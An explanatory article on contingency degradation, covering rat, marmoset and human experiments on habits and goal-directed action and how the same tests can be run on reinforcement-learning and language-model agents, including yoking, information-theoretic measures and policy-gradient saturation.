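# Contingency degradation in artificial agents: free rewards, actions without effect, and what persistence shows

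## What is contingency degradation, and what has it shown in animals and people?

Contingency degradation is an experimental procedure in the psychology of learning. A researcher trains an animal or a person to perform an action for a reward, then weakens the link between the two, usually by giving the reward whether or not the subject acts, and records whether the action continues. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. If it presses less, its pressing evidently depended on what pressing achieved. If it presses as much as before, something else may be sustaining the behaviour, which psychologists have usually taken to be habit. The procedure needs only an action, an outcome and control over the link between them, so a researcher can also run it on an artificial agent, such as a program that learns from reward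 or one that uses software tools.

In this literature, an action is anything the subject can either do or not do. An outcome is the event the experimenter links to the action, most often food, drink or money. The contingency between them is the degree to which the outcome depends on whether the subject acts. An event can follow another every time without depending on it, as daybreak follows the cock's crow but would come without it.

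### Goal-directed actions and habits

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever now triggers the pressing. An observer cannot tell which by watching. Psychologists call an action goal-directed when it depends on both knowledge of what the action causes and the current value of that outcome, as Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014) define it in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the subject has repeated it or earned rewards for it there, without any expectation of the outcome playing a part. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, give the example of a driver who means to stop at the dry cleaner's but goes straight to work on autopilot. They trace the distinction to a 1980s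 theory in which both kinds of control coexist. In this theory, the expected outcome drives the action early in training, and repetition strengthens the association between situation and action until it can produce the behaviour alone.

A goal-directed action requires a belief that the action causes an effect and a desire for that effect, so an experimenter can test for it by altering either one. Outcome devaluation alters the desire. Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, let rats eat their fill of one of two kinds of pellet, then offered them the two levers that had earned those pellets. Neither lever delivered anything for the first five minutes, so the rats could not learn from new presses that one lever now brought an unappealing pellet. They still favoured the lever for the other pellet, which required them to remember which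 pellet each lever had earned and combine that memory with what they now wanted.

Contingency degradation weakens or removes the causal link between an action and its reward without changing how much the animal wants the reward. The animal wants the pellet as much as before, but pressing the lever makes less difference or none to whether it arrives. On the theory that Watson and colleagues describe, an action that persists after either treatment counts as a habit.

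### Measuring the link

The standard measure of contingency is ΔP ("delta P"), the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \text{not } A)$$

P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome when the subject acts, and P(O | not A) is its probability when the subject does not. Experimenters usually divide a session into one-second intervals without signaling them to the subject. An interval with a press produces the outcome with probability P(O | A), and an interval without a press produces it with probability P(O | not A).

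In the degradation phase of the experiment by Halbout and colleagues, the first press in any second produced a pellet with probability 0.05. One lever's pellet never came without a press, so ΔP for that lever was 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. The other lever's pellet also dropped with probability 0.05 in every second in which the rat did not press, so its ΔP was 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Over a 20-minute session, a rat could expect 60 of the degraded lever's pellets whether it pressed that lever every second or never.

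Contingency can be degraded without being removed entirely. Jackson, Horst and colleagues (2016), in *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, trained marmosets, which are small monkeys, to touch shapes on a screen for fruit juice. Touching produced juice with probability 0.1 per second, and one of the two juices also came free with probability 0.05 in each second without a touch. This left ΔP at 0.05 for that juice, compared with 0.1 for the other. A marmoset that stopped touching under this schedule would lose half its juice. The five healthy animals still cut back faster on the degraded action than on the intact one, so they were sensitive to the contingency even though acting on it did not increase their intake. Nine others, with damage to one of two regions at the front of the brain, showed no such difference between the two actions.

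### The founding experiments and their control

Before 1980, experimenters had trouble varying the contingency without making the reward probabilities depend on how fast the animal responded. Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, solved the problem by programming the two probabilities second by second. Fifty-seven rats learned to press a lever for water under a high positive contingency, and Hammond then moved them to lower, zero or negative ones. Pressing declined as the contingency did. At zero contingency, a press was exactly as likely to bring water as it had been in training, so a fall in that probability cannot explain the decline. Only the other term of ΔP, the chance of water without a press, had changed.

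With one lever and one reward, though, a rat that receives free water may press less simply because it is less thirsty or spends its time at the spout. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson addressed this in a 1998 experiment that Griffiths and colleagues recount. In the experiment, rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then delivered one of the two outcomes freely, with the same probability whether or not the rat performed the matching action. The rats selectively reduced that action, whereas satiety and distraction should have reduced both actions alike.

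*Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* (Morris, Cyrzon and colleagues, 2018) explains why the same design separates causation from the rate of reward. Free rewards make both actions equally less worth performing, because the subject can now get something without either. But a free chocolate looks just like an earned one, while a cracker can only have come from the action that produces crackers. A preference for the cracker action therefore reflects what the action causes.

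The control doesn't rule out the possibility that a rat might have tired of the freely given flavour, which would be an accidental devaluation. A choice test held separately from the feeding sessions, with both levers present and no food, largely rules this out. Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one's world*, added a comparison with sessions without free juice. Their marmosets responded less when the free juice matched the earned one, but free juice of the other kind made no significant difference.

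Healthy animals do not always pass the degradation test. Halbout and colleagues found no selective effect in any group of rats after five days of degradation. After ten days, the rats with a history of cocaine injections had shifted away from the degraded lever, but the drug-free comparison rats had not (p = 0.44). The drug-free rats had adjusted at once when the experimenters devalued a pellet, so their pressing was goal-directed by the other classic test. Halbout and colleagues suggest that these rats were just slow to learn the new contingency, perhaps because the two pellets were so similar.

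Brain lesions can also affect performance on one test but not the other. Griffiths and colleagues report that damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain, leaves rats less sensitive to devaluation but still sensitive to degradation. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reviews rat studies in which damage to hippocampal structures had the opposite effect. If both tests detected a single condition called "habit", an animal should not pass one and clearly fail the other.

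### Free outcomes, extinction and omission

Authors use "contingency degradation" for schedules that differ in important ways. For Hammond's successors it mostly means adding free outcomes. Watson and colleagues gloss it as the response no longer producing the outcome, and Molinero and colleagues as a reversal in which responding prevents the reward. These are three separate manipulations:

- With free outcomes, the reward arrives whether or not the subject acts, and the action itself still pays as often as before.
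- In extinction the reward ends altogether, so neither acting nor waiting produces it.
- Under omission, acting prevents the reward or makes it less likely. ΔP is negative and the subject gains by holding back.

In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) tested the same people on all of them. In each of twelve two-minute blocks, participants could press the space bar or not, and could receive rewards of 25 pence. After each block they rated the effect of pressing from −100 (it always prevented the reward) to 100 (it always caused it). The table gives averages from five of the blocks for 27 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 27 healthy controls.

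| Schedule | P(O given A) | P(O given no A) | ΔP | Seconds with a press: controls / patients | Rating: controls / patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact link | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 62% / 56% | 56 / 54 |
| Free outcomes, partial | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 38% / 53% | 22 / 33 |
| Free outcomes, full | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 29% / 38% | 10 / 8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38% / 48% | −15 / −21 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 20% / 21% | −55 / −33 |

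Full degradation and extinction both have a ΔP of zero, but people responded to them differently. The controls pressed more often when no reward came than when rewards came freely, even though they rated pressing as less effective. In both groups, ratings at zero contingency rose with the density of reward, so frequent free rewards seem to give people a slight illusion of control. Extinction also removes the reward along with the contingency, so a subject that stops may have noticed that its action no longer matters, or only that there is nothing left to get.

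Animals can also respond to omission, though not always by stopping. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice pressed a lever for laser stimulation of their own dopamine neurons. Pressing dropped at once when the laser stopped working. In a later phase, stimulation came every 10 seconds if the mice left the lever alone, and each press postponed it by 15 seconds. The mice pressed less and less over three sessions. Pigeons, by contrast, peck at a key that lights up shortly before grain arrives, and keep pecking even when each peck cancels the grain. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared such trials with others in which grain came at a matched ("yoked") frequency regardless of pecking. The birds were sensitive to the negative contingency, but it did not eliminate the pecking, so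 an animal can evidently register that an action loses it food and still perform it.

### Evidence from people

Morris and colleagues ran the two-outcome design on 25 people with schizophrenia and 25 healthy adults, who tilted an on-screen vending machine left or right for chocolates or crackers. Either tilt delivered its snack with probability 0.2 per second, and one of the snacks also dropped with probability 0.2 when the participant did nothing. Healthy adults preferred the action that still affected whether its snack arrived, and lowered their causal rating of the other, degraded action. The participants with schizophrenia did neither. They kept performing the degraded action and rating it as a cause, although in an earlier phase they had picked out the better-rewarded button as readily as the healthy adults.

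People with OCD feel driven to repeat actions, such as checking a lock, that they often recognise as pointless. One family of theories attributes this to mistaken beliefs about what the actions achieve, and another to an overactive habit system. In Vaghi and colleagues' experiment, the patients' causal ratings did not differ significantly from those of the controls, so they had noticed the changes in contingency. But they pressed more than the controls at ΔP = 0.3 (p = 0.017), and the difference at ΔP = 0 was marginal (p = 0.08). Vaghi and colleagues classed people as habitual if they pressed at least as much in the partly degraded block as in the intact one. Twelve of the 27 patients met this criterion, against 2 of the 27 controls. The researchers concluded that the patients' actions were disconnected from their knowledge, consistent with a bias towards habit.

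The patients' own explanations only partly support that conclusion. All the participants who described the zero-contingency blocks recognised that pressing made no difference, but 10 of 22 patients said they had kept pressing, compared with 1 of 27 controls. Only 9 per cent of the patients attributed this to habit. More said they were checking whether anything had changed, or pressing "just in case" the rewards stopped.

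Molinero and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Pressing carried no penalty, and at ΔP = 0.3 it still doubled the chance of a reward, so anyone who wanted money had good reason to press in every second of the two-minute block. At the average rates in the table, the patients could expect about 55 rewards in that block and the controls about 50. The study's clearest sign of "habit" was therefore the more profitable behaviour. The patients also reduced their pressing less than the controls when the contingency fell from 0.6 to zero (p = 0.03). Extra presses earned nothing at zero contingency, but they lost nothing either, so this comparison is not much better at separating a habit from a harmless choice.

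To remove the ambiguity, Molinero and colleagues used a test in which continued pressing cost money. They also varied the amount of training, which Vaghi and colleagues had not done. Over three days, participants learned to press keys in response to shapes on a screen. A press paid with probability 0.6, and not pressing paid nothing. One shape appeared in 24 two-minute training blocks and another in only 6. In the test blocks, a press still paid with probability 0.6, but waiting paid with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. In the terms used above, this is a mild form of omission rather than a free-outcome schedule at ΔP = 0. If long training builds habits and the test detects them, people should have found it harder to stop pressing for the heavily trained shape.

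Heavier training did not make people's pressing more persistent. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, pressing fell from 90 to 38 per cent of seconds for the heavily trained shape and from 88 to 36 per cent for the other. A second experiment with 57 people and a third with 147 also found no effect of training. The strength of the evidence for no effect varied. The data favoured it by about 7 to 1 in the first experiment. In the largest, they favoured it by only 2.6 to 1 when comparing the two shapes within each person, and by 4.5 to 1 when comparing separate groups on their first test block.

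Some participants kept pressing, apparently because they still believed that pressing produced the reward. In all three experiments, the stronger this belief was in a participant's ratings, the less that participant's pressing declined. Molinero and colleagues classify such presses as goal-directed actions based on an outdated belief. *Habits Need Time*, a preprint on the related devaluation test, similarly argues that when briefly trained people keep working for a devalued reward, the likely reason is a failure of the testing procedure.

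This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the test as a sign of habit. Habit theory's key prediction about the test is that more training should increase persistence. Without that relation, persistence alone does not justify inferring a habit, in a patient or in anyone else. Molinero and colleagues warn against circular reasoning in which researchers assume that a group has disordered habits, find that the group persists, and then take the finding as proof that the test measures habits. Watson and colleagues similarly note that a subject that fails to adjust after devaluation may be confused, may never have learned the original link, or may be trying out alternatives. They add that a small study can miss an adjustment that did occur.

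The negative result does not show that people lack habits, or that the test can never detect them. Three days may be too short, and the instructions told participants that rewards could come without a press, which probably helped them notice the change. Outcome devaluation has been little better at detecting habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which longer training failed to make behaviour less sensitive to devaluation. Habits have appeared more readily under time pressure. In one experiment that Molinero and colleagues describe, people wrongly gave heavily practised responses when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. Participants who have two minutes to decide whether to press a key have ample time to override any habit.

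## How can the link between action and result be broken for an artificial agent?

An experimenter degrades a contingency for a rat by reprogramming the feeder. An artificial agent's environment is often itself a program, so the experimenter can directly edit the code that connects an action to its result. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward, describe such an environment with two functions. The transition function P(s′|s,a) gives the probability that the situation, or state, changes from s to s′ when the agent takes action a. The reward function r(s,a) gives the reward for taking that action in that state, and can include chance. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network.

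### Editing the environment

In this example, an agent can either press a button or wait. In training, pressing brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and waiting brings it with probability 0.1, so ΔP is 0.8. The table shows how various edits change these numbers. The last column gives the average reward per step for an agent that always pressed in training and keeps pressing.

| Procedure | What changes | P(reward given press) | P(reward given wait) | ΔP | Reward if it keeps pressing |
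|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact link | Nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Free reward | r no longer depends on the action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Yoked reward | r repeats the reward of a twin that always presses | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Action without effect | P after a press becomes P after a wait | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Action without effect, plus yoked reward | Both P and r | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
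| Tool that reports success and changes nothing | P for the world, but not for the tool's reply | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Omission | r for pressing and r for waiting trade places | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

Free reward requires changing only r. The experimenter rewards waiting as often as pressing, as Hammond did with water, and leaves the transitions unchanged, so the button still lights up when pressed. Adding the same bonus at every step would not work. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy. With a bonus of 0.5, the average reward would be 1.4 for pressing and 0.6 for waiting, so the gap would still be 0.8.

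In yoking, one agent receives at each step whatever reward its twin has just earned, so both get the same rewards at the same moments but only the twin controls them. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) did this with two copies of a small language model. The twins have to make their random choices independently. If they share a random seed, the number from which a program generates those choices, they will act identically at first, and the copied reward will follow the yoked agent's own presses just as it did in training.

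To remove an action's effect, the experimenter edits the transition function so that P(s′|s,press) equals P(s′|s,wait). This usually amounts to extinction, because in most tasks the reward depends on the state that the action brings about, such as an open door or a repaired file, and disappears along with the effect. (If r rewards the press itself, the experimenter has to edit r too.) In the example, the reward of an agent that keeps pressing falls from 0.9 to 0.1 per step, and it would fall to zero if waiting had never been rewarded. If the agent then stops pressing, it may have responded only to the loss of reward. The experimenter can remove this ambiguity by adding yoked reward from a copy whose button still works, which keeps the agent's reward at 0.9. The door still stays shut, so an agent that can see it has evidence of the change that a purely free-reward schedule would not provide.

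An experimenter can also remove only part of an action's effect. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. A coin toss decides whether each light changes, but in room i of n, a pull has probability i/n of changing the light regardless of the coin. ΔP therefore rises evenly from 0 in room 0 to 0.5 in room n, where the light always changes after a pull and changes half the time without one.

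Engineers planning for hardware failure study a related problem. *Cutting Your Losses* (2019) models a robot that loses some of its actuators and must then choose among the actions that still work. A degradation test, by contrast, has to keep the action available after it stops having any effect, because otherwise the agent could not persist in it.

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a command that saves a file. If the tool leaves the file unchanged but returns the same success message a working tool would, ΔP is zero for a saved file but unchanged for a success message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" more broadly, for any response that looks successful but does not answer the request. That includes some faults in which the action works normally. For instance, the "silent corruption"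 in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) alters only the value that the tool returns, and the underlying data end up as they would after a successful call.

### Where the agent can adapt

A rat in a degradation experiment uses one brain to learn and remember, but in an artificial agent the experimenter can switch learning and memory on and off separately. Breaking the link between action and result therefore tests different things, depending on which are switched on.

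If training continues after the change, the agent can adapt through its weights, the numbers in the neural network that training adjusts. The experiment then tests whether the learning algorithm weakens an action that no longer earns more reward than the alternatives, and how many updates that takes. In the simulated agent of *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), how quickly responding declined after degradation depended on how long the agent had previously trained with reward. Copies of an agent therefore need the same amount of earlier training for a fair comparison.

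A language model with fixed weights can still adapt through its context, the text it is processing, which may include its earlier actions and their results. An experiment on such a model tests whether it infers from that record that its actions have stopped working, so the results must appear in the text. A reward that goes only to a training algorithm is invisible to the model and has no influence once training is off. Clearing the context restores the model's original behaviour.

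A policy with frozen weights and no memory cannot adapt. Its probability of pressing in a given state is fixed, and reward is not among its inputs, so we know before the experiment begins that it will persist under free reward. If the press loses its effect, the agent may even press more. An agent that has learned to press at a closed door and walk on when the door opens will now stand there pressing until the episode (a single run of the task) ends. Abel and colleagues measure an agent's plasticity by how much its observations influence its actions, and an agent that always does the same thing scores zero. They note that one could instead measure the influence on the agent's policy or internal memory. This comes closer to what a degradation test needs, because the agent at the door responds to what it sees but its policy never changes with experience.

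To study one of these routes, an experimenter has to block the others. To find out how earlier rewards had changed a model's weights, Schulz cleared the prompt before the next task. Schulz also reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past updates, because those averages could have carried over the effects of earlier training.

### What to hold fixed and what to measure

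The rate of reward matters most, because subjects readily notice it. In a study by Csifcsák and colleagues, people whose rewards and losses matched those of a yoked partner did not report having less control by the end of the task. *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* contrasts that result with its own experiment, in which the frequency of reward changed along with the contingency and participants did report less control. A fall in reward can evidently alert people to a loss of control that they would otherwise miss.

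The earlier two-outcome design, with chocolates for one action and crackers for the other, controls for the reward rate in animals and people but does not transfer directly to most reinforcement-learning agents. These agents receive reward as a single number, which is the same for both snacks. The experimenter would have to show the agent which snack had arrived and give it a way to use that information.

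The penalty for acting should be the same in every condition, since changing it can alter the action rate by itself. Schulz applied a penalty of 0.2 to one of the model's two possible first answers, to represent the effort of pressing a panel, so even the yoked copy could gain by choosing the other answer.

When success normally ends an episode, removing the action's effect keeps the episode running and gives the agent more chances to act. The total number of presses will then go up even if the agent's tendency to press has not. Fixing the number of steps per episode, or counting presses per opportunity, avoids this.

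Visible cues can reveal that the link between action and result has been broken. Morris and colleagues told the participants in their vending-machine experiment that the machines were malfunctioning and sometimes released a snack at random. A similar sentence in a language model's prompt would make the experiment test whether the model can use a hint rather than whether it can detect the change. The researchers did hide one cue by releasing earned snacks at the end of the one-second interval instead of immediately after the press, which made them harder to tell from free ones. With software agents, error codes and unusually fast replies can also reveal the change.

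The main measurement is the action rate, which is how often the agent performs the trained action when it has the chance. An experimenter can separately measure how fast this rate declines, in training updates, or in steps when the agent adapts through its context. It is best to record the agent's other actions as well. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* lists several studies in which animals' behaviour at first became more variable under extinction. An agent's choices might likewise all become more random, which could lower the action rate even if the agent had learned nothing specific about the trained action. An identical copy should continue for the same time with the link intact, so that the experimenter can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

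### Contingency over many steps

ΔP relates an action to its immediate result, but an agent may act hundreds of times before any reward arrives. In that case, making r independent of the current action does not break the link. If one room gives more reward than another and the agent can walk between them, its actions still affect its reward, even though no single action is rewarded directly. The relevant outcome is the return, the total reward from a given step onwards.

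Arumugam and colleagues measure how much information an agent's actions carry about its returns:

$$I(A;Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z \mid s)\big)\right]$$

A is the action, Z is the return and S is the state. The term inside the brackets measures how much the distribution of returns after a particular action differs from the distribution of returns across all the actions the agent might take in that state. The average of this term over the agent's behaviour is the mutual information between action and return, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the return.

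Suppose the agent with the button makes one choice and presses with probability 0.5. The probability of a reward is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If we know the action, the probability is 0.9 for pressing or 0.1 for waiting, and either way 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The action therefore provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the reward. If a reward is equally likely after pressing and waiting, knowing the action removes no uncertainty and the measure is 0.

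The measure depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the environment. With the same button, an agent that presses 90 per cent of the time scores only 0.21 bits, and one that presses 99 per cent of the time scores 0.025. An agent that always presses scores exactly 0, although the link is fully intact, because an action that never varies carries no information about the result. ΔP has the same problem, since P(O | not A) can't be estimated if the agent never waits. A well-trained agent is likely to be behaving this way when the degradation test begins.

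The solution is to intervene on the action by setting it from outside, for example with a coin toss, and see what follows. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any policy that gives every action some chance will work. If the next state does not depend on the action under one such policy, then it does not under any other. They choose actions uniformly at random, which in the button example restores the 0.53 bits. An experimenter can do this on a separate copy of the agent, so that the forced actions do not affect the agent being tested.

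When twins share a random seed, their presses and rewards are correlated in the record. Intervention shows that the yoked twin's presses do not cause its reward, because the reward stays the same when the twin is forced to wait.

A related quantity, empowerment, takes the maximum over all the ways an agent could act. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives the standard definition for a sequence of n actions:

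$$\mathcal{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

If we replace the future state with the reward in the one-step example, the maximum is again 0.53 bits, which the agent reaches by pressing half the time. Abel and colleagues draw on a distinction between potential and actual influence. The distinction fits the agent that always presses, because it could affect its reward but its present behaviour carries no information about that reward.

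Longer sequences introduce another complication, because rewards can affect actions. Imagine an agent that presses whenever the previous step brought a reward. Even if all the rewards are free, its presses and rewards will be related. Directed information, which Abel and colleagues generalise, counts only the influence that runs from actions to what follows. At each step it asks how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

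$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

For this agent, with rewards as the observations, the sum is zero.

Intervening on a single action can also understate the contingency, since an agent forced to wait may press a moment later and lose almost no reward. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) avoids this by varying the whole policy and measuring the mutual information between the policy's parameters and the total reward of an episode. A degradation test might compare full episodes in which the agent is allowed to press with full episodes in which it is not.

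None of these information measures shows whether acting helps or hurts. The omission schedule, which gives a reward with probability 0.1 for pressing and 0.9 for waiting, has the same 0.53 bits as the intact link. An experimenter still needs ΔP, or the difference in average return, to tell them apart.

### Church's objection to yoking

In 1964 Russell Church argued that yoking is biased when the partners are different animals. Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, examined this problem in experiments where an animal could prevent a puff of air by closing its eyelid in time. Its yoked partner received a puff whenever the animal in control did, whether or not the partner had closed its own eye.

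To see where the bias comes from, suppose one rabbit needs 10 puffs before it starts to blink in time, and another needs 40. With the quick rabbit in control, the puffs stop after 10 and its slow partner never learns. With the slow rabbit in control, both receive 40 and both learn. Across the two pairings, the rabbit in control learns both times and the yoked rabbit only once, although learning depends only on the number of puffs. Testing more pairs would not remove the bias, because it always favours the animal in control. Cormier tried several remedies on 228 subjects, including matching the partners beforehand and yoking animals to themselves, and concluded that the difference between avoidance and yoked rabbits in this kind of experiment was entirely due to bias.

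Schulz points out that identical copies of a model avoid the problem. If one copy needs 40 rewards to learn something, so does the other. Chance can still make the two diverge, but it doesn't systematically favour either, so running more pairs does reduce the error. The nearest equivalent in animals is to yoke each animal to itself. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026) let mice press a lever that sometimes gave them a shock, then replayed the same shocks at the same times while a second lever was available. Each mouse came to the second lever with experience of the first. Researchers can avoid this with a model by starting both copies from the same saved file.

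Copying does not remove every artefact of yoking. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes an objection by Church and Lerner to experiments on rats with severed spinal cords. A rat received a shock to the leg whenever the leg dropped into a salt solution, and the shock made the leg jerk up. Its yoked partner received the same shocks regardless of where its own leg was. The first rat's leg would spend less time in the solution even if neither animal learned anything, because each shock came just when it would lift that leg out. The same could happen with two identical agents if a reward immediately changes what they do next, for instance by moving them away from the button. Running the pair with frozen weights and no memory would reveal such a difference. Alternatively, the experimenter can compare the copies' action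 probabilities in the same set of situations, without rewards.

Machine-learning researchers had yoked agents before anyone did so with language models. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled their movement. Their "active" agent played Atari video games, and a "passive" agent with the same design learned from the same recorded steps in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that had been enough for the active agent. In a second version, they trained one agent, copied it and froze the original's weights. The original then kept playing to supply data for the copy. The copy played near-optimally at first, but its play deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest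 games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to neural networks' inaccurate value estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data. An agent that acts for itself will try an overrated action and discover the mistake, which a passive agent cannot do. The recorded rewards still followed the recorded actions, so the experiment did not degrade the contingency. The passive agent lacked only the ability to choose the actions. But the experiment shows that further training can ruin a learned behaviour that is still rewarded, so a decline after degradation means little unless the agent is compared with a copy that kept training with the contingency intact.

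## When does it make sense to keep acting after the link is broken?

Under free reward, the agent with the button earns an average of 0.9 per step whether it keeps pressing or stops. It may keep pressing because it has nothing to gain by stopping, or because it has no way of finding out that anything has changed. Persistence in such a test may therefore reflect neither habit, as psychologists have usually thought, nor mistaken beliefs about what the action does, as critics of the test have suggested.

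### Nothing to gain by stopping

One common way to train agents, including language models, is called policy gradient. The agent has a number for each action, its preference, and a formula called softmax converts the preferences into probabilities. Training nudges the preferences in whatever direction would raise the average reward. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the average rate at which each preference moves:

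$$\dot{\theta}(a) = \pi(a)\,U(a)$$

Here θ(a) is the preference for action a, π(a) is the action's probability, and U(a) is its advantage, meaning how much more it earns than the policy earns on average. Suppose an agent presses with probability p, and let Q(press) and Q(wait) be the average rewards for the two choices. The policy's average is pQ(press) + (1−p)Q(wait). Subtracting this from Q(press) gives the advantage of pressing, (1−p)[Q(press) − Q(wait)], so the preference for pressing moves at the rate

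$$p(1-p)\,[Q(\text{press}) - Q(\text{wait})]$$

During training, the difference in the brackets was 0.8. Under free reward it is zero, so the whole expression is zero for any value of p, and on average nothing pushes the agent to stop pressing. The same is true if pressing loses its effect but has no penalty. The agent's reward then drops sharply, but waiting would not restore it, because pressing and waiting both yield 0.1.

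In the standard update that Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) analyse in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, the collapse itself does not, on average, put the agent off pressing. Training programs usually compare each reward with a running estimate of the average, called a baseline. Just after the change the baseline would still be near 0.9, so rewards would tend to fall short of it by the same amount whether the agent pressed or waited, and the effects on the two actions cancel on average. Single updates are not zero, so chance can still move the agent, as it can a language model trained on random rewards. Chance matters less as the agent becomes more certain, because the variance of the update is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of pressing. At p = 0.99 the variance is only 4 per cent of what it is at p = 0.5.

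Now suppose each press carries a penalty of 0.2, like the one in Schulz's experiment. Under free reward, waiting is then better by 0.2. The push on the preference for pressing is −0.05 at p = 0.5 but only about −0.002 at p = 0.99, roughly 25 times weaker. If training adjusts only the preference for pressing, and the step size is 0.1, the agent needs on average about 5,400 updates to go from p = 0.99 to 0.5. From p = 0.999 it needs about 51,000, so an agent that learned to press more thoroughly while pressing worked takes longer to unlearn it.

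Garg and colleagues call this condition policy saturation and list a sudden change in the environment after training among its causes. Saturation can be worse with three or more actions, because a very bad action lowers the average reward and makes a mediocre action look good. Mei and Osband give an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the policy starts by choosing the worst action 94 per cent of the time. It drifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly initialised policy spent about 8 million updates near a suboptimal choice. Neither experiment broke a link between action and reward, but an agent whose link breaks late in training could start from a similar position.

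A different learning rule can reverse the result of a degradation test. Many programs add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. With a bonus of weight τ, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). At τ = 0.2, an agent would press the intact button 98 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent of the time under free reward. An experimenter would conclude that it was sensitive to the contingency, which is true in the sense that its choices follow the difference in value between actions. But it earns no more of the original reward by pressing less, and an otherwise identical agent without the bonus would have kept pressing.

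Garg and colleagues' own remedy has a similar side effect. Their update changes only the preference for the action the agent took, so the effects of presses and waits that bring less reward than expected no longer cancel. They prove that a baseline above every available reward then moves the policy towards a mixture of actions, which is an even split when the actions give equal rewards. If the button stopped working, this agent would start to press less, until its baseline fell to match the lower reward. Under free reward the baseline would still be accurate, so this would not happen. Such an agent could pass a test based on extinction and fail one based on free rewards, because only extinction lowers the reward.

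### Out-of-date estimates

Other agents store an estimate of each action's value and usually take the action with the highest one. Suppose one moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives, and waits on 5 per cent of trials to keep its information up to date. Before the change, its estimates are 0.9 for pressing and 0.1 for waiting. Free reward raises the true value of waiting to 0.9, but the agent can learn this only from trials on which it waits. After n waits, 0.9ⁿ of the gap between the estimate and the true value remains on average. Closing 90 per cent of the gap takes about 22 waits, or about 440 trials.

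If each press carries a penalty of 0.2, the estimated value of pressing is 0.7, and the estimated value of waiting overtakes it after about 14 waits, which takes about 280 trials. Until then, the agent presses because it estimates that pressing is worth more. Its estimates are wrong, but they were right when the agent learned them, and it has had few chances to correct them.

The agent notices much sooner when an action loses its effect. The value that changes is then the value of pressing, which the agent samples on 95 per cent of trials, so it closes 90 per cent of the gap in about 23 trials. It needs about 19 times as long to register free rewards. A researcher who saw the agent adjust quickly in extinction and slowly under free reward might suspect a habit, but the only difference is how often the agent sees the evidence.

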